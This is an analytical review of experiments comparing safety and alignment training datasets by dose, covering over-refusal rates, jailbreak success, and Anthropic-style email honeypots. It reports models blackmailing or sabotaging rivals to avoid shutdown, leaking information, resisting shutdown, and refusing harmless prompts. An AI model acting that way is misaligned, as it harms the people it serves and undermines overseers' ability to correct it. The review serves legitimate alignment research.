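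That number depends on what the examples contain. At the standard dose of 1,000, the average success rate of the attacks fell from 63 percent to between 4 and 7 percent with the three best styles of reasoning. With reasoning copied directly from DeepSeek-R1, a larger model, it fell only to 38 percent. In much of the copied reasoning, DeepSeek-R1 rejected the harmful request but hesitated over its framing, such as whether to play the character requested in the jailbreak. In a test with 250 examples per version, removing these cases along with other flawed ones cut attack success from 45 to 21 percent. Removing only the other flawed ones made no difference.

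Li and colleagues used smaller steps between doses when deciding on the composition of their 2,400-example dataset. They fine-tuned a Llama model on 600 to 1,800 safety examples and tested it on 2,000 harmful prompts from the same source. The unsafe rate fell from 2.75 percent at 600 examples to 1.00 percent at 1,000, and then only to 0.70 percent at 1,800. Over-refusal stayed between 11 and 13 percent, so it doesn't always rise with the dose. The lowest dose had already brought the unsafe rate below 3 percent, so the steep part of the curve, and probably the half-effect dose, lies below 600 examples.

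These experiments don't establish 1,000 examples as a general rule, because that count is a different share of the training data in each one. A thousand safety examples make up about 5 percent of the data in Bianchi and colleagues' mixture, 91 percent in Zhang and colleagues', and all of it in the series by Li and colleagues. None of the three groups tested more than 2,000 examples, so they could not have found a plateau at 10,000.

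The curve sometimes turns upward again. In *SafeMERGE* (2025), two Qwen models gave more harmful answers after 2,500 safety examples than after 500.

### Whether the ranking depends on the dose

A developer who compares datasets at a small dose needs to know whether the best one would still be best at a large dose. *Refuse without Refusal* (Kim and Kim, 2026) is one of the few direct tests of this. Kim and Kim rewrote the responses to a set of harmful requests in three styles: a stock refusal such as "Sorry, but I can't help with that request", an explanation of why the request is dangerous or illegal, and a refusal followed by an explanation. They fine-tuned four base models on 256, 512, 1,024 and 2,048 examples in each style. The main experiment used 256 safety examples and 1,024 ordinary instructions.

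The table shows the share of harmless but alarming-sounding prompts that each model answered properly, first with 256 safety examples and then with 2,048.

| Model | Refusal only | Explanation only | Refusal and explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 46% → 18% | 65% → 66% | 40% → 34% |
| Mistral-7B | 55% → 43% | 76% → 66% | 52% → 48% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 54% → 39% | 68% → 59% | 48% → 43% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 42% → 19% | 71% → 56% | 47% → 37% |

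Explanations alone ranked first on every model at every dose, the result Kim and Kim emphasize. The ranking of the other two styles was less stable. With 256 examples, plain refusals did better than refusals with explanations on three of the four models, but with 2,048 they did worse on all four. On Llama, plain refusals went from 6 points ahead to 16 points behind, so a developer who chose between these two styles based on the 256-example results would have picked the worse one for 2,048 examples. On Mistral and Gemma, the gaps were only 3 to 6 points, and chance could explain the change.

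The published results for Llama and Qwen with 1,024 refusal-only examples are identical in every column, which looks like a copying error. Neither the stable first place nor the reversal depends on those results.

The harmful requests provide little evidence about which style is best. On one of the two test sets, every model complied with at most 5 percent of them after only 256 examples, leaving hardly any room for improvement. On the other, models trained on explanations alone often complied slightly more than the rest, and Mistral reached 12 percent at 512 examples. Explanations therefore help mostly by reducing over-refusal, and they may make models slightly less safe.

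### Plotting harm and over-refusal together

Some safety datasets reduce harmful answers partly by making the model refuse more requests of all kinds. Zhang and colleagues normally included 100 harmless requests with their 1,000 safety examples. When they left these out, attacks succeeded 1.3 to 2.0 percent of the time, compared with 4.0 to 7.3 percent with them included. But the models trained without harmless requests refused up to 54.7 percent of harmless test prompts, which a plot of harm alone would not show. Refusing that often would make them close to useless for anyone with a question about a sensitive subject.

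Dou and Yang (2026), in *MOSAIC*, found a similar trade-off with a fixed dose. They fine-tuned a Llama model on 1 million tokens and varied only the mixture of safety conversations, harmless borderline requests and instruction-following examples. A random mixture cut the success rate of one multi-turn attack from 76 to 1 percent, but it also raised over-refusal on one test from 11 to 36 percent and lowered the model's score for following precise instructions from 75 to 47 percent.

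They found another mixture by repeatedly testing the model and adjusting the data. It cut the same attack's success rate only to 15 percent, but over-refusal fell to 9 percent and the instruction-following score rose to 78 percent. A different attack succeeded 63 percent of the time against the model trained on this mixture, compared with 17 percent for the random one. Which mixture is better depends on how much a developer minds each kind of failure.

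A sensible way to show such results is to plot the harmfulness rate against the over-refusal rate, with a point for each dose or mixture. Meta plotted candidate mixtures this way in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). If one dataset's points are lower on both axes than another's, that dataset is better for any developer. If the two sets of points cross, the better dataset depends on how much over-refusal the developer will accept.

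Li and colleagues varied the amounts of safety data and over-refusal data separately. (Over-refusal data here means harmless requests that sound alarming, with helpful answers.) These are some of their results:

| Safety examples | Over-refusal examples | Unsafe rate | Over-refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,200 | 0 | 0.85% | 12.0% |
| 1,200 | 600 | 1.45% | 4.0% |
| 1,200 | 1,200 | 1.10% | 1.4% |
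| 1,000 | 600 | 1.90% | 3.2% |

With 1,200 safety examples, adding 1,200 over-refusal examples cut the number of wrongly refused prompts from 60 to 7 out of 500. Unsafe answers rose from 17 to 22 out of 2,000, a difference small enough to be due to chance, so the over-refusal examples did little if any harm to safety on this test.

A horizontal comparison can also use a target that includes both rates, such as an unsafe rate below 2 percent and an over-refusal rate below 5 percent. Safety examples alone did not meet that target at any of the seven doses, because over-refusal never fell below 11 percent, but a mixture of 1,000 safety examples and 600 over-refusal examples met it. An efficiency ratio based only on the unsafe rate would not show this difference, since 800 safety examples were enough to bring that rate below 2 percent.

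### Why the curves flatten

The plateau may occur because later examples repeat what the model has already learned. Zhang and colleagues built their training prompts by combining 200 harmful questions with 20 jailbreak templates. A random 1,000 of the 4,000 combinations would include nearly every question and every template, so the next 1,000 would add new pairings but almost no new content. Their curve would probably flatten at around 1,000 examples even if a more varied dataset could have kept improving the model.

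Li and colleagues tested the effect of variety at a fixed dose of 1,200 examples. They used patterns in a language model's internal activity to estimate which safety topics each prompt touched, then picked prompts that covered many topics in few words. Models trained on these prompts gave unsafe answers 8.9 percent of the time, averaged over six tests, compared with 13.1 percent for a random selection. This suggests that a random sample contains a lot of repetition. However, a selection designed to cover as few topics as possible averaged 13.2 percent, almost the same as random, when it would be expected to do worse if variety is what matters.

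Whether extra examples are redundant also depends on the model. When Li and colleagues went from 2,400 random examples of WildJailbreak, the largest rival dataset, to all 262,000, the Llama model's average unsafe rate fell from 17.7 to 10.8 percent, so the extra examples contained something it still had to learn. The Qwen model's rate barely changed, from 10.2 to 10.1 percent.

A test that is too easy can also produce a plateau. In the series from 600 to 1,800 safety examples, training on 1,000 examples left 20 unsafe answers out of 2,000, and training on 1,800 left 14. This may be a real improvement that the test can't detect. Results on harder tests vary by model. With a 19,000-example rival dataset, the Llama model answered 8.1 percent of one set of jailbreak prompts unsafely after training on 2,400 examples and 7.3 percent after training on all 19,000. It still had plenty of room to improve,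 so that plateau appears genuine. On the same prompts, the Qwen model's unsafe answers fell from 13.4 to 8.8 percent, so its curve had not flattened yet.

A larger dose also means more gradient steps, which could account for part of the early gain and for the later rise in over-refusal. In the series by Li and colleagues, training on 1,800 examples took three times as many steps as training on 600. *Semantic Loss Guided Data Efficient Supervised Fine Tuning for Safe Responses* (2024) offers some support for this explanation, because its models became safer and also refused more harmless requests as they continued training on a fixed dataset.

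The number of training steps can't explain every result, though. Bianchi and colleagues mixed their safety examples into such a large set of instructions that going from 0 to 2,000 safety examples lengthened training by only about 10 percent, yet over-refusal rose sharply. The larger share of refusals in the data is a more likely cause there than the extra steps.

Overfitting to a few patterns is the best-supported explanation for the rise in over-refusal. Kim and Kim showed that a repeated opening phrase can cause over-refusal even when the phrase is unrelated to refusing. When they put "Thank you for asking!" in front of every explanation in the safety data, the share of harmless prompts that the Llama model answered fell from 65 to 45 percent. The share was 40 percent with a stock refusal in front and 55 percent with 15 different wordings of the refusal. A fixed opening probably makes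 it easier for the model to associate alarming words with one kind of response.

In another experiment, they added the stock refusal only to training examples containing a particular word. When the word was "shoot", the model answered 72 percent of harmless prompts containing it, down from 88 percent. Its answers to prompts about killing, stealing and drugs hardly changed. Its answers to prompts about money got worse for no obvious reason, so the effect was not entirely limited to the chosen word.

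Over-refusal has causes besides stock refusals. In the *Semantic Loss* experiments, it also grew under a method that trains models away from unsafe answers instead of toward refusals. Kim and Kim's explanation-only models still failed to answer between a quarter and almost half of the harmless prompts. If all the alarming requests in the training data are dangerous, a model may learn to treat alarming words as a sign of danger, however the responses are phrased. That would explain why a few hundred harmless counterexamples help so much.

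These explanations are compatible, and their importance probably varies between datasets, but they lead to different advice. If examples are redundant, a developer should look for more varied ones. If the test is saturated, the developer needs a harder test before deciding that more data is useless. If the model has overfitted to certain words, more examples of the same kind may make the overfitting worse. *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting* (2025), which adds safety examples to later training on other tasks, also reports shrinking gains and growing over-refusal, and recommends smaller, carefully selected sets.

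### How closely the tests resemble the training data

Most of these curves come from tests that closely resemble the training data, and the plateau could be in a different place on other tests. Li and colleagues chose their mixture of 1,200 safety and 1,200 over-refusal examples using prompts from the same sources as the training data. On those prompts, over-refusal was 1.4 percent and the unsafe rate was 1.1 percent. On outside tests, the finished dataset gave 28 percent over-refusal and a 4 percent unsafe rate. The finished dataset differed from the one used to choose the mixture, but that is unlikely to explain a twentyfold difference in over-refusal.

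Zhang and colleagues took their 100 harmless training requests from XSTest, a standard set of 250 harmless prompts that sound alarming, and measured over-refusal on the remaining 150. XSTest was built around a few types of misleading wording, so the model had already trained on prompts similar to most of the test prompts. Their harmful test questions are a somewhat better test of generalization, because they came from a different collection than the training questions and the attacks rephrased them in new ways.

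Even the grammatical form of the training examples can matter. Bianchi and colleagues trained some models on harmful questions ("How do I break into a house?") and others on the same requests as instructions ("Write a step-by-step guide to breaking into a house"). The models trained on questions complied with harmful instructions more often than the others did. In Kim and Kim's experiment, after training on 256 examples with explanations alone, the Llama model complied with 2 percent of a set of direct harmful requests but 25 percent of a harder collection. Testing only the direct requests would have made 256 examples look sufficient.

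All of these tests also measure how a model responds to a request, unlike the email honeypot. A curve that counts only responses to harmful requests can't show whether a thousand examples of refusing them would help in the honeypot.

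## Experiments that compare unlike datasets: Anthropic's 28-fold result

Ordinary safety data seems to do little to reduce misalignment in the email honeypot. In a scaled-down version of Anthropic's post-training, focused on alignment data, that Kutasov and colleagues ran on a small Claude model, the misalignment rate fell only slightly and leveled off early. When Anthropic trained the Claude 4 models, most of its alignment data was chats without tools. Such data had been enough for models that mostly chat, but not for a model that can read a company's email and act on it.

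They then compared two kinds of data that might fix the problem, one that closely resembles the honeypots and one made up of chats in which a person asks for advice. This comparison produced the 28-fold figure. The evidence that the advice data did better is fairly good, but the size of the difference is much less certain.

### Training on staged temptations

Kutasov and colleagues first trained on data that closely resembled the test. They had Claude generate tens of thousands of scenarios in which an AI system has a strong goal and an unethical way to reach it. In some, the AI could sabotage a competing AI's work to avoid being shut down. Claude Sonnet 4 responded to these scenarios, a judge model discarded the responses in which Sonnet 4 took the unethical option, and the researchers fine-tuned Sonnet 4 on the rest.

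About 10,000 of these transcripts (30 million tokens) lowered the average misalignment rate on the three honeypots from 22 to 15 percent. This is a small effect given that every transcript showed an assistant resisting a temptation much like those in the test. Choosing transcripts with the preference model, which Anthropic uses to score responses in RL, worked even worse. The researchers think the preference model, like Claude itself, was a poor guide to how an AI should behave in such situations.

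One of their examples suggests what was wrong with the data. An AI that assesses damage to fishing boats is being tested against a rival system, and the winner will handle all repairs in the region. Staff emails suggest sabotaging the rival. The AI declines, but most of its response is about what the contest means for its goals, and it mentions integrity only briefly. A filter that checks only the AI's actions will keep this transcript.

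To get better responses, the researchers added instructions to the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model) while Claude was responding, then removed them before training. They tried instructions to be honest, to be transparent, and to defer to human judgment. The best version combined several of these, telling Claude to admit uncertainty, oppose deception, and object openly to unjust rules while leaving the final decision to humans. Claude then discussed its ethical obligations at more length in its responses. Training on 29 million tokens of these responses reduced the misalignment rate to about 3 percent, and training on 85 million reduced it to about 1 percent.

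The drop from 15 to 3 percent is a vertical comparison at nearly the same dose. The scenarios came from the same set, so most of the difference must come from the responses. Filtering can leave datasets of different sizes, so the researchers repeated some measurements with every dataset cut to 8,000 transcripts and got similar results.

*Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* (2026) also found that transcripts of good behavior can differ in their effects. Its researchers had Claude and Gemini carry out the same tasks under the same benign instructions, then fine-tuned a model on each set of transcripts. Both sets made the model leak information more often in honeypot runs. The rate rose from 4.6 percent to 11.0 percent with Claude's transcripts and to 15.5 percent with Gemini's.

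### Advice about someone else's dilemma

In the "difficult advice" dataset, the user faces the dilemma instead of the AI. The user could reach a reasonable goal by breaking a norm or getting around oversight. The assistant has nothing at stake and only gives advice, which is in line with Claude's constitution, the document in which Anthropic describes how it wants Claude to behave.

In an example that Kutasov and colleagues picked at random, the user is a security architect for a power grid. Staff must approve any automated defense that could affect more than 10 percent of the network, because an automated response once cut off 47,000 customers. Attackers have started to exploit the approval delay, and the user asks whether to raise the threshold to 20 or 25 percent. Claude declines to name a number, because it thinks the decision belongs to the operations teams, executives and perhaps regulators.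 It suggests ways to speed up approval and proposes letting the system take easily reversible measures on its own.

Claude generated the dataset in six steps:

1. It divides the constitution into sections that different prompts can address.
2. It invents scenarios in which a user needs help with a difficult problem with moderately high stakes.
3. It drafts a prompt for each scenario.
4. It reviews the prompt and improves it, for example by cutting background that a real user wouldn't give.
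5. It writes a response, with an added instruction to follow the constitution.
6. It reviews the whole transcript alongside the relevant section of the constitution and rewrites the response to fit that section as well as possible.

Three million tokens of this data lowered Sonnet 4's misalignment rate from 22 percent to about 1 percent. The researchers then left out individual steps to see which mattered. Without step 4, the rate was 2 percent, which is within the error bars of the full version. Without step 6, it was 19 percent, barely better than the untreated model's rate.

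Their explanation is that the model learns ethical reasoning as well as correct answers from the advice data. By reasoning they mean the explanation that the user sees; they turned off the model's separate thinking in all of these datasets. The model's behavior in the email honeypot fits this explanation. Models that chose blackmail often argued that being wiped would end their ability to serve American interests. After training on advice, Sonnet 4 listed five options, rejected blackmail as manipulative, and accepted the wipe as the result of a legitimate company process. The advice data contained no examples of an AI facing that choice.

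### How certain the 28 is

The figure of 28 comes from dividing 85 million tokens of honeypot data by 3 million tokens of advice data. Both doses gave a rate of about 1 percent, so this is a horizontal comparison. But the comparison uses only one dose of advice data, and both rates are so low that small errors in them change the ratio a lot.

A rough calculation shows how large. It is only an illustration, because it draws a power law through the two honeypot results (3 percent at 29 million tokens and 1 percent at 85 million):

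rate = 3 · (D / 29)^(−1.02)

D is the dose in millions of tokens, and the rate is in percent. The exponent is close to −1, so halving the rate takes about twice as much data. The table shows how much honeypot data it would take to match the advice model, depending on that model's true misalignment rate.

| True rate of the advice model | Matching dose of honeypot data (million tokens) | Efficiency ratio |
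|---|---|---|
| 3% | 29 | 10 |
| 2% | 43 | 14 |
| 1% | 85 | 28 |
| 0.5% | 168 | 56 |

The error bars include 2 percent, so the measurements can't clearly distinguish a ratio of 28 from one of 14. Sampling error could make the range even wider. For example, if the advice model's rate of 1 percent came from 300 runs, the ratio could be anywhere from 10 to about 140, even before allowing for error in the honeypot curve.

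The choice of formula matters less, as long as the honeypot data can eventually bring the rate to zero. A logistic curve that starts at 22 percent and falls toward zero gives ratios of 15 and 54, compared with 14 and 56 for the power law. But if honeypot data can't bring the rate below 0.5 percent and the advice model's true rate is lower than that, no amount of honeypot data would match it, so there would be no ratio.

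A safer claim is that the advice data was at least ten times as efficient at reaching 3 percent. Reaching that level took about 29 million tokens of honeypot data, and 3 million tokens of advice data probably did at least as well. The ratio could be much higher, because less advice data might also have been enough.

Counting transcripts instead of tokens would also change the result. At 3,000 tokens each, 85 million tokens of honeypot data would be about 28,000 transcripts. The power-grid transcript has roughly 1,100 tokens. If that is typical, the advice dataset has about 2,700 transcripts and the ratio is close to 10. An advice dataset of that size couldn't have supplied 8,000 transcripts for the size-matched check. The check is good evidence about the different versions of the honeypot data, but it is probably weak evidence about the 28-fold figure.

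### The effect of rewriting the responses

The two datasets differ in who faces the dilemma and in how Claude wrote the responses. Both used added instructions, but only the advice data went through the final rewriting in step 6. To separate their effects, a researcher would need to train on honeypot transcripts rewritten in the same way.

Most of the reduction in data may have come from the rewriting. The logistic curve above predicts about 15 percent for 3 million tokens of honeypot data, while the advice data without its final rewriting gave 19 percent. That prediction extends the curve far below the lowest dose tested, so it doesn't show that honeypots are better, but it does mean there is little evidence that the advice format itself reduces the amount of data needed. A developer who already has a set of honeypot prompts should probably try rewriting the responses before replacing the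 prompts.

Experiments on small open models support the idea that explanations in the responses matter. In *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, De la Fuente and Conmy (2026) used only math problems to train a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model to put its final answers in a box, though they wanted it to do so for every kind of question. After training on examples alone, the model boxed 10.3 percent of its answers to other questions, compared with 94.5 percent when each training response began with a sentence saying that the model always boxes its final answer.

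However, a sentence unrelated to boxing ("This is one question from a larger set of problems") raised the figure to 62.5 percent. De la Fuente and Conmy have no explanation for this. Other filler sentences had smaller effects, and none came close to the effect of the stated reason. Still, some of the benefit of adding reasons to training data may come from something other than their content.

They also tried two richer behaviors, concern for animals and resistance to being shut down, on another small Qwen model. For each, GPT-4.1 wrote responses and then rewrote them to make the reasons more explicit. A third version replaced most of those reasons with ordinary practical ones. The rewritten responses had the strongest effect on resistance to shutdown, while the original and rewritten responses both had a stronger effect on concern for animals than the version with practical reasons. So explicit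 reasons can strengthen bad behavior as well as good, and a developer who rewrites responses has to be careful about which values the rewriting adds.

The results also depend on which model rewrites the responses. When the Qwen model rewrote them itself, the trained behaviors were weaker than with GPT-4.1's rewriting, but the model kept more of its ability to answer difficult science questions. Rewriting by Claude Sonnet 5 also reduced that ability. Anthropic used Claude Sonnet 4 to write training data for Claude Sonnet 4, which may have avoided this loss, but a developer who trains a different model on Claude's responses might not avoid it.

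### Training close to the test

Kutasov and colleagues also ran several of their models through an older version of Anthropic's automated alignment assessment, which covers a broader range of bad behavior than the honeypots. The model trained on 3 million tokens of advice had the best overall score for misaligned behavior, ahead of the models trained on about 30 million and 85 million tokens of honeypot data. In Anthropic's shorter account of the work, Kutasov and colleagues state that training on prompts very similar to the honeypots did not improve performance on the assessment.

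This result is stronger evidence for the advice data than the 28-fold figure is. If honeypot data doesn't improve the score at all, adding more of it won't match the advice data's result, so there is no efficiency ratio on this test. The ranking also doesn't depend on counting a handful of bad runs near zero.

To see why the two tests can disagree, suppose a developer is worried about 100 kinds of situations and tests the model on three of them. Before training, the three results are a reasonable guide to the other 97. If the developer then trains on scenarios that closely resemble the three, the measured rate might fall to zero while the model behaves as badly as ever in the other situations. The dataset would look very efficient because it changes only the behavior that the test measures. A dataset that made the model slightly better in all 100 situations would look less efficient on this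 test, even though it would be more useful.

A rate of zero on the three tests is also no longer good evidence of how the model behaves in the other 97 situations. Kutasov and colleagues give this as a reason to avoid the method for broad problems, though they consider it sensible for narrow ones, such as a specific jailbreak. Their example from a released model is Claude Sonnet 4.5, which almost never blackmailed anyone after training on synthetic honeypots but misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations far from its training data.

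The honeypot data resembled the test but still needed far more tokens than the advice data, which makes the result more impressive. But the advice data wasn't entirely independent of the test either. Its pipeline started from a summary of the behavior that worried the researchers, a model's willingness to take extreme action to advance its own interests. The researchers also tried many datasets and used the honeypots to judge them. The best of many noisy results is usually somewhat lucky, so a new test of the same dataset might give a slightly higher rate.

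Publishing a test can cause similar problems, because descriptions of it can end up in the training data of later models. Kutasov and colleagues avoided this by using models whose pretraining predated the published scenarios, but researchers who use newer models may not have that option. *Narration-of-Thought* (2026) tested whether a prompting method would reduce blackmail and corporate espionage in the public scenarios. None of its four models took a harmful action in any of 48 runs, with or without the new prompts, so the experiment couldn't measure a benefit. The study concludes that a real test needs harder and less public scenarios.

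A model's behavior can also change a lot elsewhere while its score on the blackmail test stays at zero. In *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026), no version of OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b model blackmailed anyone, before or after RL on a constitution. But a judge marked 1.0 percent of its answers to other questions as subtly misaligned before the training and between 15.0 and 40.5 percent after it, depending on the kind of rules in the constitution. Those figures include answers that the judge flagged as politically sensitive, so the standard is looser than the one for blackmail.

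Some of the difference between models can reappear in new scenarios. *AM-Bench* (2026), a newer set of honeypots, still finds high misalignment rates for Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.20 in its media scenarios, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5 are at or near zero. A researcher repeating the comparison of honeypot and advice data would learn more from a model that still fails. Anthropic has since searched many simulated deployments for new problems and found frontier models taking harmful actions in some of them.

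### Replications on open models

Kutasov and colleagues ran most of their experiments on models of two sizes, Sonnet and Haiku, and say they have no systematic evidence about how the methods scale. They warn that other companies' base models may respond differently, and that details of Anthropic's training setup may matter in ways they haven't documented. They also acknowledge that they can't fully explain why several of the methods work.

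In *Constitutional adapters*, Lowet and Kurzeja (2026) tested the general approach on open models with up to 8 billion parameters. Claude Opus 5 wrote about 18,000 documents (45 million tokens) based on Claude's constitution, some of them advice chats and others stories about well-behaved AI systems. It also wrote a control dataset of the same size, based on a handbook about careful work that doesn't discuss values. Lowet and Kurzeja then trained small add-ons that change how a model behaves while the rest of the model stays frozen.

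The add-ons trained on the constitution data almost completely stopped a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model from leaking embarrassing information in email honeypots. They also made the model harder to jailbreak, although the training data contained no jailbreaks or harmful requests. The control data made it easier to jailbreak, so well-written text in the same format can't explain the constitution data's improvement. Subtracting the control add-on from the constitution add-on usually worked best, but it raised over-refusal by 10 to 18 percentage points. The effects were somewhat smaller and more variable in three other model families.

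Lowet and Kurzeja had earlier trained on examples of failed and successful jailbreaks, and the resulting add-ons generalized poorly to new jailbreaks. That agrees with Anthropic's finding that data unlike the test can work better than data close to it. But Lowet and Kurzeja used 15 times as much data as Anthropic's 3-million-token advice dataset, and mixed advice with stories, so their results don't show how efficient advice data is.

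LASR-Callum's model page *qwen3.6-27b-tulu-0-100-nothink-assistant_loss_only* describes a dose series for advice data. The group fine-tuned a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model on about 1.5 million tokens in each run, mixing difficult advice with ordinary instruction data in varying proportions. It tested the models on agentic misalignment scenarios and on ODCV-Bench, which measures whether an agent breaks rules to meet its targets.

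| Share of advice data | Approximate dose of advice (tokens) | Agentic misalignment | ODCV-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (no fine-tuning) | 0 | 65.5% | 37.2% |
| 10% | 150,000 | 38.7% | 24.7% |
| 20% | 300,000 | 25.3% | 19.2% |
| 40% | 600,000 | 19.5% | 15.4% |

Both rates fell at every step, and the gains became smaller as the dose grew. The agentic misalignment rate halved somewhere between 150,000 and 300,000 tokens, and the ODCV-Bench rate halved at slightly more than 300,000. These doses are a fifth or less of the amount Anthropic used, so the replication supports the claim that a little advice data can have a large effect on another developer's model.

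Some of the effect may come from fine-tuning itself, since the untreated model had none, while the others were also trained on ordinary instructions. To check this, LASR-Callum trained a model on the instruction data alone, but lists it as not yet evaluated. If that model's agentic misalignment rate were 45 percent, for example, the advice data would account for much less of the drop to 38.7 percent.

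The size of advice data's advantage over honeypot data may also depend on the misalignment rate at which the two are compared. Between the last two doses, doubling the advice data reduced agentic misalignment by about a quarter. In Anthropic's experiment, tripling the honeypot data reduced misalignment by about two-thirds. If adding advice data has a similarly small effect on Claude, its advantage would be larger than 28-fold at higher misalignment rates and smaller at lower ones. This is only a possibility, because the two experiments used different models and tests. Checking it would require testing several doses of both datasets on the same model, and none of these replications included honeypot transcripts.

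## Experiments that add documents before fine-tuning

Anthropic's honeypot data and advice data were alternatives, but one alignment dataset can also build on another. For example, a developer can train a model on synthetic documents about good behavior and then fine-tune it on examples of that behavior. To measure what the documents add, researchers train one of two copies of a model on the documents, fine-tune both copies on the same series of doses of the examples, and compare the dose-response curves.

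The documents could change the curve in several ways. If they multiply the effect of every example, the efficiency ratio is the same at every dose. If they are worth a fixed number of examples, the ratio shrinks as the dose grows. If they are worth 10,000 examples, 1,000 fine-tuning examples have the effect of 11,000, a ratio of 11, but 10,000 have the effect of 20,000, a ratio of 2. The documents could also lower the curve's floor, in which case no amount of fine-tuning alone would reach the same level.

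### Model Spec Midtraining

A Model Spec is a document describing how a developer wants its models to behave, such as Anthropic's constitution for Claude. In their study of midtraining, Li and colleagues start from the idea that a model can learn different things from the same examples of good behavior. A model that has seen an assistant accept correction many times might have learned a principle, or only a habit for that kind of conversation. Documents that discuss the spec are meant to supply the reasons for the behavior.

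They wrote a spec about self-preservation for the email honeypot. It covers how fear of being shut down can distort judgment, and why an AI with limited knowledge shouldn't trust its own argument that the ends justify the means. It also draws on Buddhist ideas about impermanence to encourage calm about being replaced. They generated 41 million tokens of documents about this spec and trained two 32-billion-parameter Qwen models on them, both of which had already been post-trained. They then fine-tuned the models on single-turn conversations in line with the spec, with or without reasoning traces (the thinking the assistant writes before it answers).

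| Training | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Neither documents nor fine-tuning | 68% | 54% |
| Fine-tuning with reasoning traces | 48% | 14% |
| Documents, then the same fine-tuning | 5% | 7% |

These misalignment rates are averages over four seeds. Documents alone did much worse than documents followed by fine-tuning. On both models, documents followed by fine-tuning without reasoning traces also did better than fine-tuning with traces but no documents. This result is useful to developers who check a model's reasoning for bad intentions, because training directly on the reasoning might make it less informative.

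Baines and colleagues retested the released models and got similar results. For Qwen2.5, the rate was 48 percent without documents and 3 percent with them, while for Qwen3 it was 14 percent without and 11 percent with. The benefit on Qwen2.5 is therefore well supported, but the benefit on Qwen3 shrank from 7 percentage points to about 3.

Li and colleagues kept the documents fixed at 41 million tokens and varied the fine-tuning dose from 1,250 to 80,000 samples. The models trained on documents did better at every dose. On Qwen2.5, they needed about 40 times less fine-tuning data for similar results. On Qwen3, they needed about 60 times less without reasoning traces and about 10 times less with them.

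The largest dose is only 64 times the smallest, which limits what these ratios can show. Unless the researchers extrapolated, the ratio of 60 has to come from comparing roughly the smallest dose with documents to roughly the largest dose without them, so they could not check whether it holds at other misalignment rates. They could check the ratio of 40 over only a slightly wider range. The ratio of 10 could hold over much of the dose range, from 1,250 samples with documents against 12,500 without them to 8,000 against 80,000.

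The scaling curves also come from a single seed, and their error bands show only variation between test scenarios. If the one run with documents and 1,250 samples happened to go well, the ratio would be too high, and the error could be large if the curve is flat there.

The best results have no measured ratio. Baines and colleagues report that the fine-tuning set used for them has 9,963 examples. If the ratio of 40 held at that dose, fine-tuning alone would need about 400,000 samples to reach 5 percent on Qwen2.5, which is five times the largest dose in the experiment.

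The advantage of adding documents can disappear at high doses. On Qwen3 with reasoning traces, the misalignment rate approached zero both with and without documents. The documents may only help the model reach the same low rate sooner, or the scenarios may be too easy to show a remaining difference. Li and colleagues say harder tests are needed to find out.

They also compared different documents at the same dose by writing three specs with the same five rules. The first contained only the rules, the second explained the values behind each rule, and the third broke each rule into many more specific ones. They generated the same amounts of midtraining and fine-tuning data from each spec, and kept the two longer specs the same length. Both longer specs lowered the misalignment rate.

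The content of the documents matters as well as the amount. Explanations did more than extra rules to prevent the model from reinterpreting its safety rules to justify a harmful action. Qwen2.5 did this 20 percent of the time with the plain rules, 12 percent with the extra rules and 2 percent with the explanations. For Qwen3, the figures were 6, 2 and 0 percent.

### Counting the documents in the dose

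The ratios of 40, 60 and 10 cover only the fine-tuning data. Including the documents requires knowing the average length of a fine-tuning sample. Assuming it is 500 tokens, the developer would be replacing 80,000 conversations, or 40 million tokens, with 41 million tokens of documents and a small number of conversations.

The table shows the ratios with the documents included, assuming that fine-tuning alone uses all 80,000 samples. The last column uses 2,000 tokens per sample, because reasoning traces can be long.

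| Ratio for fine-tuning data only | Samples needed with documents | Ratio for all tokens (500 per sample) | Ratio for all tokens (2,000 per sample) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 1,333 | 0.96 | 3.7 |
| 40 | 2,000 | 0.95 | 3.6 |
| 10 | 8,000 | 0.89 | 2.8 |

Adding documents does not reduce the total number of training tokens when the fine-tuning samples are short, but cuts it by a factor of about three or four when they are long. These are the cases most favorable to adding documents, because the documents replace as much fine-tuning data as the experiment allows. If a developer would otherwise have used 12,500 samples of 500 tokens, and documents cut that to 1,250 samples, the total would rise from about 6 million tokens to 42 million.

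The experiment used only one dose of documents, so 41 million tokens may be far more than necessary. If 4 million had worked equally well, the ratio of 60 would have fallen to about 9 with short samples. Finding the smallest combination that works would require varying the doses of both documents and fine-tuning data.

Midtraining can still save money when demonstrations cost much more per token than documents. Suppose an expert has to check every conversation, at $2 each. Cutting 80,000 conversations to 1,333 would save about $157,000, while generating 41 million tokens of documents at $15 per million would cost about $600. If a model also wrote the conversations and nobody checked them, most of that saving would disappear.

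The developer can also reuse the documents. If one corpus helped with ten behaviors that each needed 40 million tokens of fine-tuning data, a 60-fold saving on each would reduce the total from 400 million tokens to about 48 million, including the documents. This assumes that the documents help equally with all ten, which nobody has shown. On Qwen2.5, where fine-tuning with reasoning traces still left a rate of 48 percent, a developer might use the documents even if they save no tokens.

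### The same examples, different values

In another experiment by Li and colleagues, the documents changed what a model learned from a dataset, not just how much of the data it needed. The fine-tuning data expressed preferences about cheese, such as cream cheese over Brie. Someone might prefer cream cheese because it is affordable, because it is American, or for no further reason.

The researchers wrote two specs, one attributing the cheese preferences to a concern for affordability and the other to a fondness for American things. They trained a separate copy of the Llama-3.1-8B base model on documents about each spec, then fine-tuned both copies on the same cheese conversations. The first model came to prefer affordable options in art, transportation and fashion. The second took more pro-America positions on economic and cultural questions. Models trained only on the documents showed these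 preferences less strongly.

If this is right, a dataset's effect depends on what the model learned before. The number of cheese conversations needed to make a model pro-America would depend on the model, and the same would apply to a dataset of refusals or ethical advice. An efficiency ratio between two datasets would then also depend on the starting checkpoint, so it could change if the developer altered an earlier stage of training.

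The effect is less reliable on other models. Baines and colleagues repeated the experiment as closely as they could on six models, with one seed each. They looked for an interaction, meaning an effect of documents and fine-tuning together beyond the sum of their separate effects:

interaction = (both) − (fine-tuning only) − (documents only) + (neither)

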